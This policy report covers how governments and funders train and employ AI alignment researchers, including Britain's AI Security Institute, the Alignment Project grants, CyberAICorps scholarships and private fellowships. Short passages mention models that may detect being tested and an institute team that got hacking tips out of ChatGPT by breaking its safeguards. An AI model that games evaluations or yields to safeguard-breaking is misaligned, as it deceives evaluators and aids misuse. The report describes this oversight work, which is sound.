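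NSF delivered the report in August 2024, a year late. The report estimated that federal agencies would need to hire 400 to 600 recent graduates with AI skills in 2028 if their AI workforce grew by 17.6% in five years, or 1,200 to 1,900 if it doubled. NSF did not model a fall in hiring. The report listed experts in "AI oversight and safety" and AI specialists with doctorates among the people the government was likely to need.

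NSF then extended CyberCorps instead of starting a separate scheme. In February 2026 it renamed the programme CyberAICorps, and in July it announced the first awards, to 14 universities, according to MeriTalk. An award for scholarships can be up to $2.5 million over three years. If all 14 were that large and each student cost $150,000, including the university's expenses, the awards would support about 230 students. Those starting two-year degrees in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2028.

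Universities can choose between a version that requires at least four cybersecurity courses and two in AI, and one that requires at least four in AI and two in cybersecurity. Even the version with more AI courses is meant to produce people who protect AI systems, for example from an attacker who tampers with their training data. This work overlaps with evaluation, because an evaluator may also try to break through a model's safeguards. But someone can learn to secure a model without learning to test whether it deceives its users.

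### What AI evaluators would need

NSF could broaden the courses without much difficulty. CyberCorps has already paid three universities to develop six courses on AI and cybersecurity, including "AI Alignment for Safe Downstream Applications". Future evaluators would also need to learn to design experiments and to test models that may detect they are being tested.

The three-year limit on support allows time for a master's degree, which may be enough for staff who run existing tests. People who invent new tests will often need a doctorate, and a scholarship could cover only its last three years. The 2022 law also provides for fellowships for master's and doctoral students, but the 2026 programme has no separate fellowship track.

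Graduates would need jobs, and the government's own AI testing centre is small, so other agencies and the national laboratories would have to create evaluation posts. Independent evaluators such as Apollo Research don't qualify as employers under the present rules. Letting graduates complete their service with these evaluators would protect them from a federal hiring freeze and still use their training, but the government would gain fewer staff.

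Pay is a harder problem, because a service obligation won't keep graduates who can easily afford to break it. Suppose a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) offers a graduate $150,000 a year more than the government does. Even after tax, the extra pay would cover repayment of a $126,000 scholarship in about two years. The people with the best offers would be the most likely to leave. A larger penalty would keep more of the strongest graduates in government, but it would also make the scholarship riskier to accept, unless the government promised to cancel the debts of people it failed to hire.

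## Britain's AI Security Institute and its alignment grants

Training an evaluator through a scholarship takes years, and Britain has mostly hired people who were already trained. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models for the British government. In 2025 it also set up the Alignment Project, which funds alignment researchers in universities and other organisations.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Earlier that year he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he recalls that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security". Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better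 reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute launched its alignment fund five months after the change, although the new name might have suggested less interest in alignment.

### Hiring AI researchers into a ministry

Until the summer of 2026, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says the institute has over 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but this count may have left out policy and administrative staff. The figures are too rough to show whether the institute grew during 2026.

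Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Someone who turns down $2 million a year for a £145,000 salary gives up about 90% of the pay, so the institute has to attract people for reasons other than money.

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute in April 2024, and he later became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that safety research was progressing too slowly, and that the shortage of senior people was even worse in technical work close to policy than in the rest of the field. He was also relieved to leave the companies, where safety work tends to speed up AI progress too. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

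Few of those who make this choice are likely to stay for a whole career. Some call such a stint a government "tour of duty". If the average tour lasts two years, the institute has to replace about half of its technical staff every year. The institute doesn't appear to publish how long its people stay, but Irving stayed for about two years.

The institute could probably afford higher salaries. The government has put £360 million into it. A hundred people on the £145,000 maximum would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and taxes, so that sum would pay them for almost 25 years. Most of the budget presumably goes on other things, such as computing, research contracts and grants. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Doubling every technical salary for a year would use about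 an eighth of the new money. But paying an engineer £290,000 would be awkward in a civil service where very few people earn close to that, and it still would not match what the companies pay.

The institute is well funded by international standards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Even if the £360 million total were spread over ten years, the British institute would receive almost five times as much per year.

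The UK AI Security Institute tells applicants that its special structure lets it "operate like a startup", but it doesn't list the rules it is exempt from. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI*, as he was leaving, that government friction has in many ways decreased, because people who use their freedom to get results tend to receive more of it. This freedom seems to depend partly on goodwill. ARPA's computing office had similar freedom in the 1960s and later lost some of it.

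### Access to models

The institute has access agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States allowed to test it, and published its findings six days after the announcement. Another team at the institute tries to break models' safeguards before criminals do, and it got hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

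The institute has no legal right to any of this access and no regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their leading models. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reported that the institute received no advance access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026. Anthropic instead gave a version with fewer safeguards to a small number of vetted American organisations, which raised concern that American controls on AI might shut Britain out. The British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before. Missing one model is a small setback, but a state that has hired good evaluators can still lose much of the benefit if an American company or the American government refuses to cooperate.

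### Burnout and a change of ministry

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several members of the institute's staff had gone on leave or sought professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. According to a Korean newspaper's account of the report, *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* by 이 (2026), four sources blamed the intense testing before each new model's release and the staff's alarm at how quickly AI was spreading and improving.

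The institute describes itself very differently. Its recruitment page promises a "close-knit and driven team", and Irving calls his post there his favourite job to date. Neither source is neutral, since the page exists to attract applicants and Irving was inviting people to apply for the post he was leaving. According to DSIT's annual report, which is less promotional, the department had been tracking the risk that falling staff wellbeing and rising absence would weaken it, and closed that risk during the year to March 2026. But this covers the entire department, and the year ended about six months before the newspaper's report.

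The report does not establish that burnout is unusually common at the institute, since "several" people out of more than 100 may be no worse than in other demanding workplaces. The explanation is easy to believe, though, because companies choose their release dates and the institute has to keep up. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has said that 12 months amounts to three generations of frontier models. If three companies each released a new generation every four months, the institute would have nine to test in a year, or about one every six weeks. More evaluators would help, but if staff burn out and leave, some of the new recruits will only replace them.

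Tarassenko was speaking about a different disruption, the reorganisation under Andy Burnham's new government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the government decided to abolish DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Tarassenko expected the reorganisation to take a year and asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The minister answered that the institute would be part of the prime minister's own office. That may be an advantage, because its advice will reach the prime minister more directly.

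The institute's leadership also changed during 2026. In May its interim director was Adam Beaumont, who had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

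Outside opinion is divided, partly because people judge the institute by different standards, such as how well it tests models and whether it can stop their release. The Cabinet Office calls it the best-funded and best-resourced body of its kind in the world. An Australian researcher told The New York Times that other governments use it as a template, but the newspaper also found that many people think its work is insufficient. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but asks in the headline whether it is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

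The institute's budget has not been frozen in the way that hurt American medical research. The October package also included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which may try to hire some of the same people.

### How the Alignment Project chose its researchers

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million, and researchers could apply for a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors would consider backing alignment work that might make money, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 more partners had joined and its funding had reached £27 million.

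AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. Staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

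At most 7.5% of the applications succeeded, compared with the 19% of early-stage applicants that NIH funded in 2025, a bad year. But the two-stage process spared about 700 unsuccessful applicants the work of writing a full proposal, and 59% of the applicants who did write one won a grant.

The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, although some of that may be computing credits rather than cash. The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A review process that selects only the best proposals tends to favour countries that already have strong universities, as ARPA's did, so the fund probably did little to start alignment research where there was none.

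### Which fields and which career stages?

The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. The institute picked three projects to illustrate the range, and Canada has described the four that it paid for:

| Leader | Field or method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded | AI design | Build an AI system with little will of its own, which checks hypotheses and shows its reasoning |
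| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Economics | Design incentives, and limits on what AI systems remember, that keep them under control |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Methods inspired by physics | Make the results of training easier to predict |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Game theory | Prove safety guarantees for groups of AI agents |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Statistics | Find out whether corrective training can be relied on after a model's release |
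| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Physics | Use simulated particle data to study how models learn |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Statistics | Estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find |

All the university researchers whose posts are known are professors or hold research chairs. Bergemann and Morris hold named professorships, and Jin, Kong and Jiang hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are part of a national scheme for AI researchers. Seven projects out of 60 are not a random sample, but they suggest that much of the money went to established scientists, who may use it to hire students and postdocs.

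The Canadian grants are too short to train many people. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that receives government money, committed $1 million and gave each project $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). That can pay for a postdoc, but a professor who uses it to take on a doctoral student will need other money for most of the degree. By contrast, ARPA's materials laboratories always had at least three years of funding ahead.

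Short grants to senior researchers have an advantage when time is limited, because these people can start at once and bring methods that the field lacks. Jiang's project, for example, brings statistical techniques for estimating very rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use. Bergemann and Morris likewise apply existing economics to a new problem. Whether these researchers have joined the field will depend on what they work on after their grants end. Some scientists who won targeted NIH grants later returned to their old subjects.

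Some of the work could also help capability research. Silverstein and Ganguli's method might make it possible to steer models towards safer behaviour, but their project will also test whether a change to a model's design makes training faster and improves performance. An AI company would want those improvements even if it had no interest in alignment. A more predictable training method would be valuable for safety, so this doesn't make the grant a mistake, but someone should check afterwards whether the research served safety or capabilities.

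The institute has a good opportunity to measure the grants' effect by comparing the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted applicants who lost, much as economists have done for NIH grants. In three years it could count how many people in each group are still working on alignment. With so few projects, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance, but a large effect would be detectable. The institute would also learn how many of the losing projects went ahead with other funding.

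### Money from the companies

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller philanthropic funds, the British research councils, and the Canadian and Australian governments.

Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said the company contributed because of a need for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That reason is sensible, and the money lets the institute fund more people. OpenAI also benefits from being associated with a respected public programme, at a very small cost for a company of its size. Amazon's credits introduce researchers to its cloud services.

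The danger is that researchers will depend on the people they are supposed to scrutinise, as critics said scholars did in the genome project's ethics programme. The outside reviewers and the moderation board offer some protection here, as they did at NIH. Funders could still influence the research through the choice of topics. A company might be willing to pay for better ways to correct a model's behaviour but not for research on whether it should build the model at all. The Alignment Project's stated aims cover only the first kind of question, and the British government had its own commercial reason for that. At the launch, it described alignment as a way to remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, a lack of trust.

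Personal connections also matter in such a small field. The project's advisory board includes a scientist from Google DeepMind and Bengio, who founded LawZero, one of the grant winners. Bengio is among the most cited researchers in AI, and LawZero may well have had one of the best proposals. Because the field has few senior people, a fund that excluded everyone with a connection would lose many of its best reviewers or applicants. Funders usually address this by publishing who took part in each decision.

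### The second round

In February 2026 the government announced that a second round would open that summer. By August, according to the project's website, the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants.

The institute gave no reason on the site, and there does not seem to be a public explanation elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the people who ran the fund had left. The institute's alignment team had managed the first round, helped applicants with their proposals and supported the winners, and several of its members joined a new organisation in June. The abolition of DSIT soon afterwards probably made things harder. The funders may also have wanted results from the first 60 projects before paying for more. A shortage of government money seems less likely, given the £120 million that followed in October, although the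 institute may not have known in August that it was coming.

Nothing similar appears to have replaced the fund. AISI's *Grants* describes two older schemes, neither designed for alignment. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks and misuse. Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects on how society can cope with AI in places like hospitals and energy grids. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears after checking milestones, which gives researchers far less freedom than ARPA gave its laboratories.

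The lost round matters more to universities than its size suggests. A professor who believed the February announcement might have kept a good postdoc on for a few months, or persuaded a colleague in mathematics to prepare a proposal. After August, that professor has less reason to plan around the institute's announcements. A fund that runs once can pay for projects, but it won't lead a department to create a permanent post.

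### Irving's new organisation

Irving announced in the spring of 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He said he would start a non-profit alignment organisation and continue to advise the institute. There is no sign that he left in protest, and he encouraged other senior researchers to apply for his job.

When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, because they had the best models and the most computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". He had come to believe that company safety teams try only a narrow range of approaches, and that independent organisations might find the approaches that work.

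The new organisation launched in June. Its founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small group that applies pure mathematics to alignment (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). They named it Sequent, then renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a new company was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). The founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's team, and more of their colleagues joined later. The main office is in Berkeley, California, though some researchers work from London and Melbourne.

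Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then gave Resolution a grant of $160 million. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Even the guaranteed part is about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving made its decision six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from its launch to announcing its winners, but it had to choose fairly between more than 800 applications, while Coefficient Giving was assessing one organisation.

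Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and plans to automate much of its research. It says it will pay well above what universities and non-profits normally offer, but won't match the shares that AI companies can give.

### A loss to the state, or a field that spreads?

This was a loss for the government. Irving had joined because of a shortage of senior technical people close to policy, and his departure worsened it. As chief scientist he spent most of his time advising across the institute, including on what its tests should measure and how officials should respond. Other colleagues took with them their experience of running an international grant programme. The state had paid for that experience, which now mostly benefits a private donor.

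A supporter of the wider field could welcome the same events. The institute brought alignment researchers together, and their experience of working with Timaeus was one reason for founding Resolution. They will now have more money and more colleagues for the same kind of research. They also plan to publish openly by default, whereas the institute shares much of its work only with certain companies and government agencies. ARPA's computing groups also lost people to companies and new laboratories, and few historians count that as a failure. Irving was moving to California anyway. The obvious alternative employers there are frontier labs, where he might have worked on a narrower set of problems.

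The second reading seems better for alignment research as a whole, with the large reservation that moving researchers between organisations does not increase their number. Resolution mainly wants experienced researchers and does not currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers, because they will be recruiting the scarce senior people who might otherwise have led new groups. They have set aside a small amount for grants to others, but the second round of the Alignment Project might have brought in dozens more teams.

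If the departures caused the institute to drop that round, the government's mistake was to let a £27 million programme depend on so few people. It could have trained more people to run the fund, or asked a research council with permanent grants staff to share the work. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most of Britain's public research money, was already one of the project's backers. The government could not have stopped Irving from going home, and requiring staff to stay longer would have put off some of those who were already taking a large pay cut.

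## Where alignment researchers train and who employs them

Resolution, the AI Security Institute and the frontier labs all want experienced alignment researchers. Estimates of how many exist vary widely, depending on whether one counts jobs, papers or skills.

### Counting jobs, papers and skills

In September 2025, organisations known for AI safety employed about 620 people full-time in technical work and about 490 in policy, governance and advocacy. AI safety is broader than alignment and also covers evaluation and protection against misuse. The number of technical staff had roughly doubled since 2022 and had grown by an average of about 21% a year since 2010.

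About 350 of the technical staff worked for non-profits and small companies, 130 for university groups, 90 for frontier labs and 50 for governments. These figures are based on websites and a good deal of guesswork, and are probably too low. They leave out most Chinese groups and academics who study safety without calling it that. They also include only 10 of the roughly 18 technical people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Other errors inflate the total, such as counting the non-profit Apart Research twice.

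The field looks larger when measured by published papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. If each safety paper in 2025 had five authors and the average author worked on two, about 3,200 people wrote one that year. That is five times the number of technical jobs, so most of these people presumably spend much of their time on other work.

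Silva made this count to argue that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years named Black communities in its abstract. The definition deliberately excludes most research on social bias, which Silva classifies as ethics. A government that considered such bias a safety problem would count a considerably larger workforce.

A third way to count is to look for people who could do the research but currently do other work. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched 403 consultancies that offer machine learning services and together employ about 3.3 million people. From LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that about 1,100 of these employees had the skills for technical machine learning research, with a range of 250 to 3,200. They also ran a three-day trial in which eight companies had to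 write code to remove selected knowledge from a model in stages. Three companies earned a recommendation for safety work, and two earned a conditional one.

This is encouraging, but only 20 of the 97 invited companies applied, so the eight were probably among the keenest. Even the most competent consultancies wanted an outside expert, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction of the work. Hiring consultancies would therefore add people who can carry out projects, but it would also place more demands on the people who can design them.

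### Doctoral places paid for by governments

Britain has a doctoral centre devoted to AI safety, SAINTS at the University of York. It plans to train 60 PhD researchers in five annual cohorts of about 12, according to the university's *Applicant FAQs*. The first cohort started in September 2024 and a full-time doctorate takes four years, so the first graduates should finish in 2028. The basic stipend is £20,780 a year, according to the university's *Safe AI PhD*, but the centre advertised £31,000 for 2026 entrants who pay British fees. Some partner organisations expect to offer jobs to graduates.

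Only some of the 60 will become alignment researchers in Resolution's sense. The centre studies how to assure the safety of autonomous systems throughout their lifecycle, and it recruits from law, sociology and health sciences as well as computing (University of York's *Safe AI training*). Its recruits may be well suited to evaluation or regulation.

Another British centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, is run by King's College London and Imperial College London and concentrates on symbolic AI, according to its *Training the next generation of experts*. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules, so researchers can sometimes prove that a system will behave correctly. These proofs do not carry over easily to the most capable models today, which are neural networks that store what they have learned in billions of numbers. The centre is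 open about its focus, but a minister who counted its students as alignment researchers because of its name would be mistaken.

Both centres belong to a much larger effort to train AI researchers. UK Research and Innovation put £117 million into doctoral centres whose students began from 2024–25, in subjects including healthcare, climate change and new commercial products (UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*). Most of that money goes to training people to use or improve AI.

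Other governments mainly support alignment students through general schemes. An American student can win a National Science Foundation fellowship, open to most sciences, or work for a professor who has a grant. The CyberAICorps scholarships, which require government service, fund training in AI security rather than alignment. The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie doctoral networks are open to any subject. Canada's safety grants, like many from Britain's Alignment Project, go to established researchers, who decide whether to hire a student. These arrangements make publicly funded alignment students very hard to count.

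### Private fellowships

Most people who train specifically for AI safety do so through short fellowships that philanthropists or AI companies fund. A fellow typically spends a few months on one project with an experienced mentor, whereas the government fellowships of earlier decades supported people for years.

The best-known training programme is MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and in autumn 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three. According to MATS, fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus $12,000 for computing, housing, meals and travel. Those who do well can apply for a six-month extension, sometimes followed by another six months, and about 80% of recent applicants received one (MATS's *Summer 2022*).

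Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months and pays fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Including about $15,000 a month for computing, each fellow costs the company roughly $125,000 over the four months, not counting mentors' time. OpenAI is running a pilot for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Smaller programmes include Pivotal, which brings people to London for nine weeks (Harvard's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*).

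| Programme | Who pays | Length | Places | Payment to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAINTS, York | British government | 4 years | About 12 a year | £20,780 a year (basic rate) |
| MATS | Mostly donors | 12 weeks | About 120 per cohort | $15,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | 4 months | 10–15 in the pilot | $3,850 a week |
| Pivotal | Mostly donors | 9 weeks | 38 in 2025 | £6,000–£8,000 |

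Anthropic pays fellows in Britain £2,310 a week, so they earn as much in nine weeks as a doctoral student on York's basic stipend receives in a year. People who could get either position have a strong financial reason to choose the fellowship.

The number of places is a poor guide to how much training people receive. MATS had 527 alumni by mid-2026, almost nine times the 60 doctoral students York will train. But at 12 weeks each, not counting extensions, the MATS places add up to about 120 years of full-time work, while York's four-year doctorates add up to 240. The fellowships suit people who need an introduction to the field and who already know how to do research or learn quickly. A doctorate gives a student time to fail at a hard problem and try again.

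### Do the fellows stay?

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have helped to found an organisation in the field. Its main alumni survey is weak evidence for these figures because the 123 respondents chose whether to take part, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that they were disproportionately engaged and successful.

If MATS had 446 alumni at the time, and 90% of the 123 respondents but only half of the other alumni were working in the field, the true share would be 61%.

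Looking people up avoids some of this bias because it doesn't depend on who answers a survey. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tracked more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships this way and also found a preliminary figure of about 80%. About 11% of the alumni went on to another fellowship. Some may have needed more training, but others probably could not find a job, which would make these fellowships a little like Japan's successive postdocs.

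Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety, and that many others do safety work elsewhere. The fellowship is therefore partly an extended trial for jobs at Anthropic, which is an efficient way to hire. This may be good for safety if the company would otherwise have hired fewer safety researchers, but it adds less to the number of researchers independent of the company.

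These figures don't show what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Programmes that choose the keenest few per cent of applicants should expect most of them to stay in the field anyway. A fellowship could measure its effect cheaply by choosing at random among applicants close to the cut-off, then comparing the careers of those accepted and rejected three years later.

### Applicants, mentors or posts?

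Many more people want to enter the field than training programs accept. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Pivotal accepts about 3%. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes fellowships rejecting hundreds and sometimes thousands of people each round.

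These rates exaggerate the competition, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 40 places, then each accepts only 4% of its applicants, but 400 people, or 40% of the total, get a place. Some programmes also leave places empty because they don't find enough applicants who meet their standards. Reviewers have little time for each application, so they probably reject some good candidates.

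Willing mentors are not especially scarce. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. Experienced researchers are much harder to find. Employers look for people who can work with little supervision because they have too few senior staff to supervise others. Those senior staff are also in demand as mentors, managers and grant reviewers. Resolution's decision not to hire people who need a lot of mentoring is consistent with this shortage.

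The number of jobs may be the tightest limit for beginners. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. If the field's technical staff, which numbered 620 in 2025, kept growing by 21% a year while 10% left, it would reach 750 a year later. Of those, 558 would be existing staff, so the field would need only about 190 new people.

That is fewer than one opening for every ten fellows. The count of jobs is certainly incomplete, but even tripling it would give only about 580 openings for more than 2,000 people. It also cannot be true that 80% of all these fellows stay in the field, because at least 1,600 people a year would then be joining a field that had about 1,100 technical and non-technical jobs in 2025. The 80% figure may be right for MATS and similar programmes, while many people from shorter or remote programmes may go on to work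 in other fields. Some fellows also already have jobs in the field, or complete two fellowships in a year.

A field can have too many beginners and too few senior researchers at the same time, as American medical research did. Paying for more introductory fellowships would make the glut of beginners worse. Funding the next stage, for example with three to five years of salary for people who have completed a fellowship, would do more to produce the senior researchers the field lacks.

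### Does public money buy researchers or higher pay?

More research funding doesn't necessarily produce more researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research and development spending goes to salaries, and that the number of scientists can't change much in the short run. When the government spends more, employers compete for the same people and bid up their pay.

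Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, expresses this as an equation:

E = N × w

Total spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average pay. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $200,000, at a total cost of $200 million. The government adds $50 million, which would hire 250 more people at the old salary. If no more researchers exist, pay rises to $250,000 and the field gains nobody. If every 1% increase in pay attracts 1% more people, the field grows to about 1,118 researchers who earn about $224,000, a gain of fewer than half the 250 people the government expected.

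Goolsbee compared government research spending with survey data on scientists' pay and found a strong effect, particularly in fields related to defence. During the American military build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy, and Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well such spending works may be 30% to 50% too high. Private companies also have to pay the higher salaries, so they can afford less research of their own.

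AEI's *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* describes a more optimistic review of the literature, which concludes that federal research money attracts private investment instead of displacing it. This is compatible with Goolsbee's result, because private spending can rise while the number of researchers stays the same. Goolsbee's result also describes the short run. Over a longer period, higher pay brings in students and immigrants, as it did in medical research.

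Romer doubted that American universities would respond. Personal computers and the internet transformed the economy in the 1980s and 1990s, but universities awarded about as many undergraduate computer science degrees in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s. One reason was that science departments marked harshly. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in certain mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in similar English courses. Students also had little information about careers. An assistant of Romer's asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned. None supplied the figures, while most of the business and law schools did.

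Romer therefore wanted the government to subsidise the supply of scientists as well as the demand for them. One of his proposals was a fellowship worth $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could use at any university and in any branch of science or engineering. The government would offer it to randomly chosen school leavers who had passed an advanced calculus exam, so that economists could compare them with similar students who got no offer. Supporting 50,000 people at a time would have cost about $1 billion a year. More recently, Dugoua (2025), in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, suggests that spending on people's education may be the most direct way to get more innovation.

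### When companies set the price

Governments account for a small share of spending on alignment researchers. Goolsbee studied defence research, where federal money could change salaries across a whole profession. Britain's £27 million for alignment grants can hardly have had that effect when frontier labs offer individual researchers millions of dollars. The labs' spending has raised the salaries that governments have to pay. Ten million pounds would employ about 69 people for a year at the AI Security Institute's maximum salary of £145,000, but only ten at £1 million each.

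Governments hire few alignment researchers relative to the much larger population of machine learning researchers they draw from, so a government could double its alignment staff without noticeably raising pay across that population. It would still have to find people who will accept less than companies offer, and their number is limited. Goolsbee's effect is probably strongest for senior researchers, who are scarce. If several new institutes try to hire from the same hundred people, much of the money will go into bidding for them.

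The labs may also be holding pay down for some researchers. Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, finds that large American employers can keep inventors' wages low by hiring fewer of them, and estimates that this reduces annual economic growth by 0.12 percentage points. If AI labs do the same, public posts would give researchers another option and might increase both pay and employment. But Lehr's evidence covers American inventors in general. Multimillion-dollar offers suggest that employers compete fiercely for the best-known people in AI, though they could still have some power to hold down beginners' pay.

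Subsidising the supply of researchers, as Romer suggested, would have mixed results for alignment. Thousands of people already want to enter the field, so general fellowships in computing would mostly address a shortage of entrants that doesn't exist. They would also give the labs more people to hire for capability research. A fellowship tied to alignment, and long enough for the holder to become independent, would be closer to what the field needs, but its holder could still join a lab's capability team when it ended.

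### Can a government favour alignment over capability research?

A government training programme can make alignment research grow faster than capability research even if more of its trainees go into capability research. Suppose there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 10,000 capability researchers, and a government trains 100 people, of whom 30 go on to do alignment research, 50 do capability research and 20 leave AI. The number of alignment researchers grows by 3%, and the number of capability researchers by only 0.5%. With these starting numbers, alignment grows faster as long as the programme produces more than one alignment researcher for every ten capability researchers.

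The companies would also have filled many of those 50 jobs without the programme, so it contributes less to capability research than it appears to. This should reassure people who mainly want alignment to catch up, but it won't reassure those who think any acceleration of AI is dangerous.

Alignment and capability research share many skills, and sometimes a training programme. Anthropic's fellowship offers a track in AI safety alongside others in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems performance, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Reinforcement learning serves both kinds of research. A ministry that helped pay for such a fellowship would have to choose between the tracks, and would still be training people for both kinds of job.

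People who know how to train models safely can also sell that knowledge. In a discussion in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, one participant knew of only two companies with roots in AI safety that sold data for reinforcement learning. The other agreed, but offered to bet that many more would appear within two years, because the business had just become very profitable. Neither had systematic figures, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many people move between alignment and capability research.

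A funder can also try to choose topics that companies neglect. Silva sorted the 2,182 safety papers by subject:

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out how a model functions inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than the supervisor) | 113 | 5.2% |
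| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) | 2 | 0.1% |

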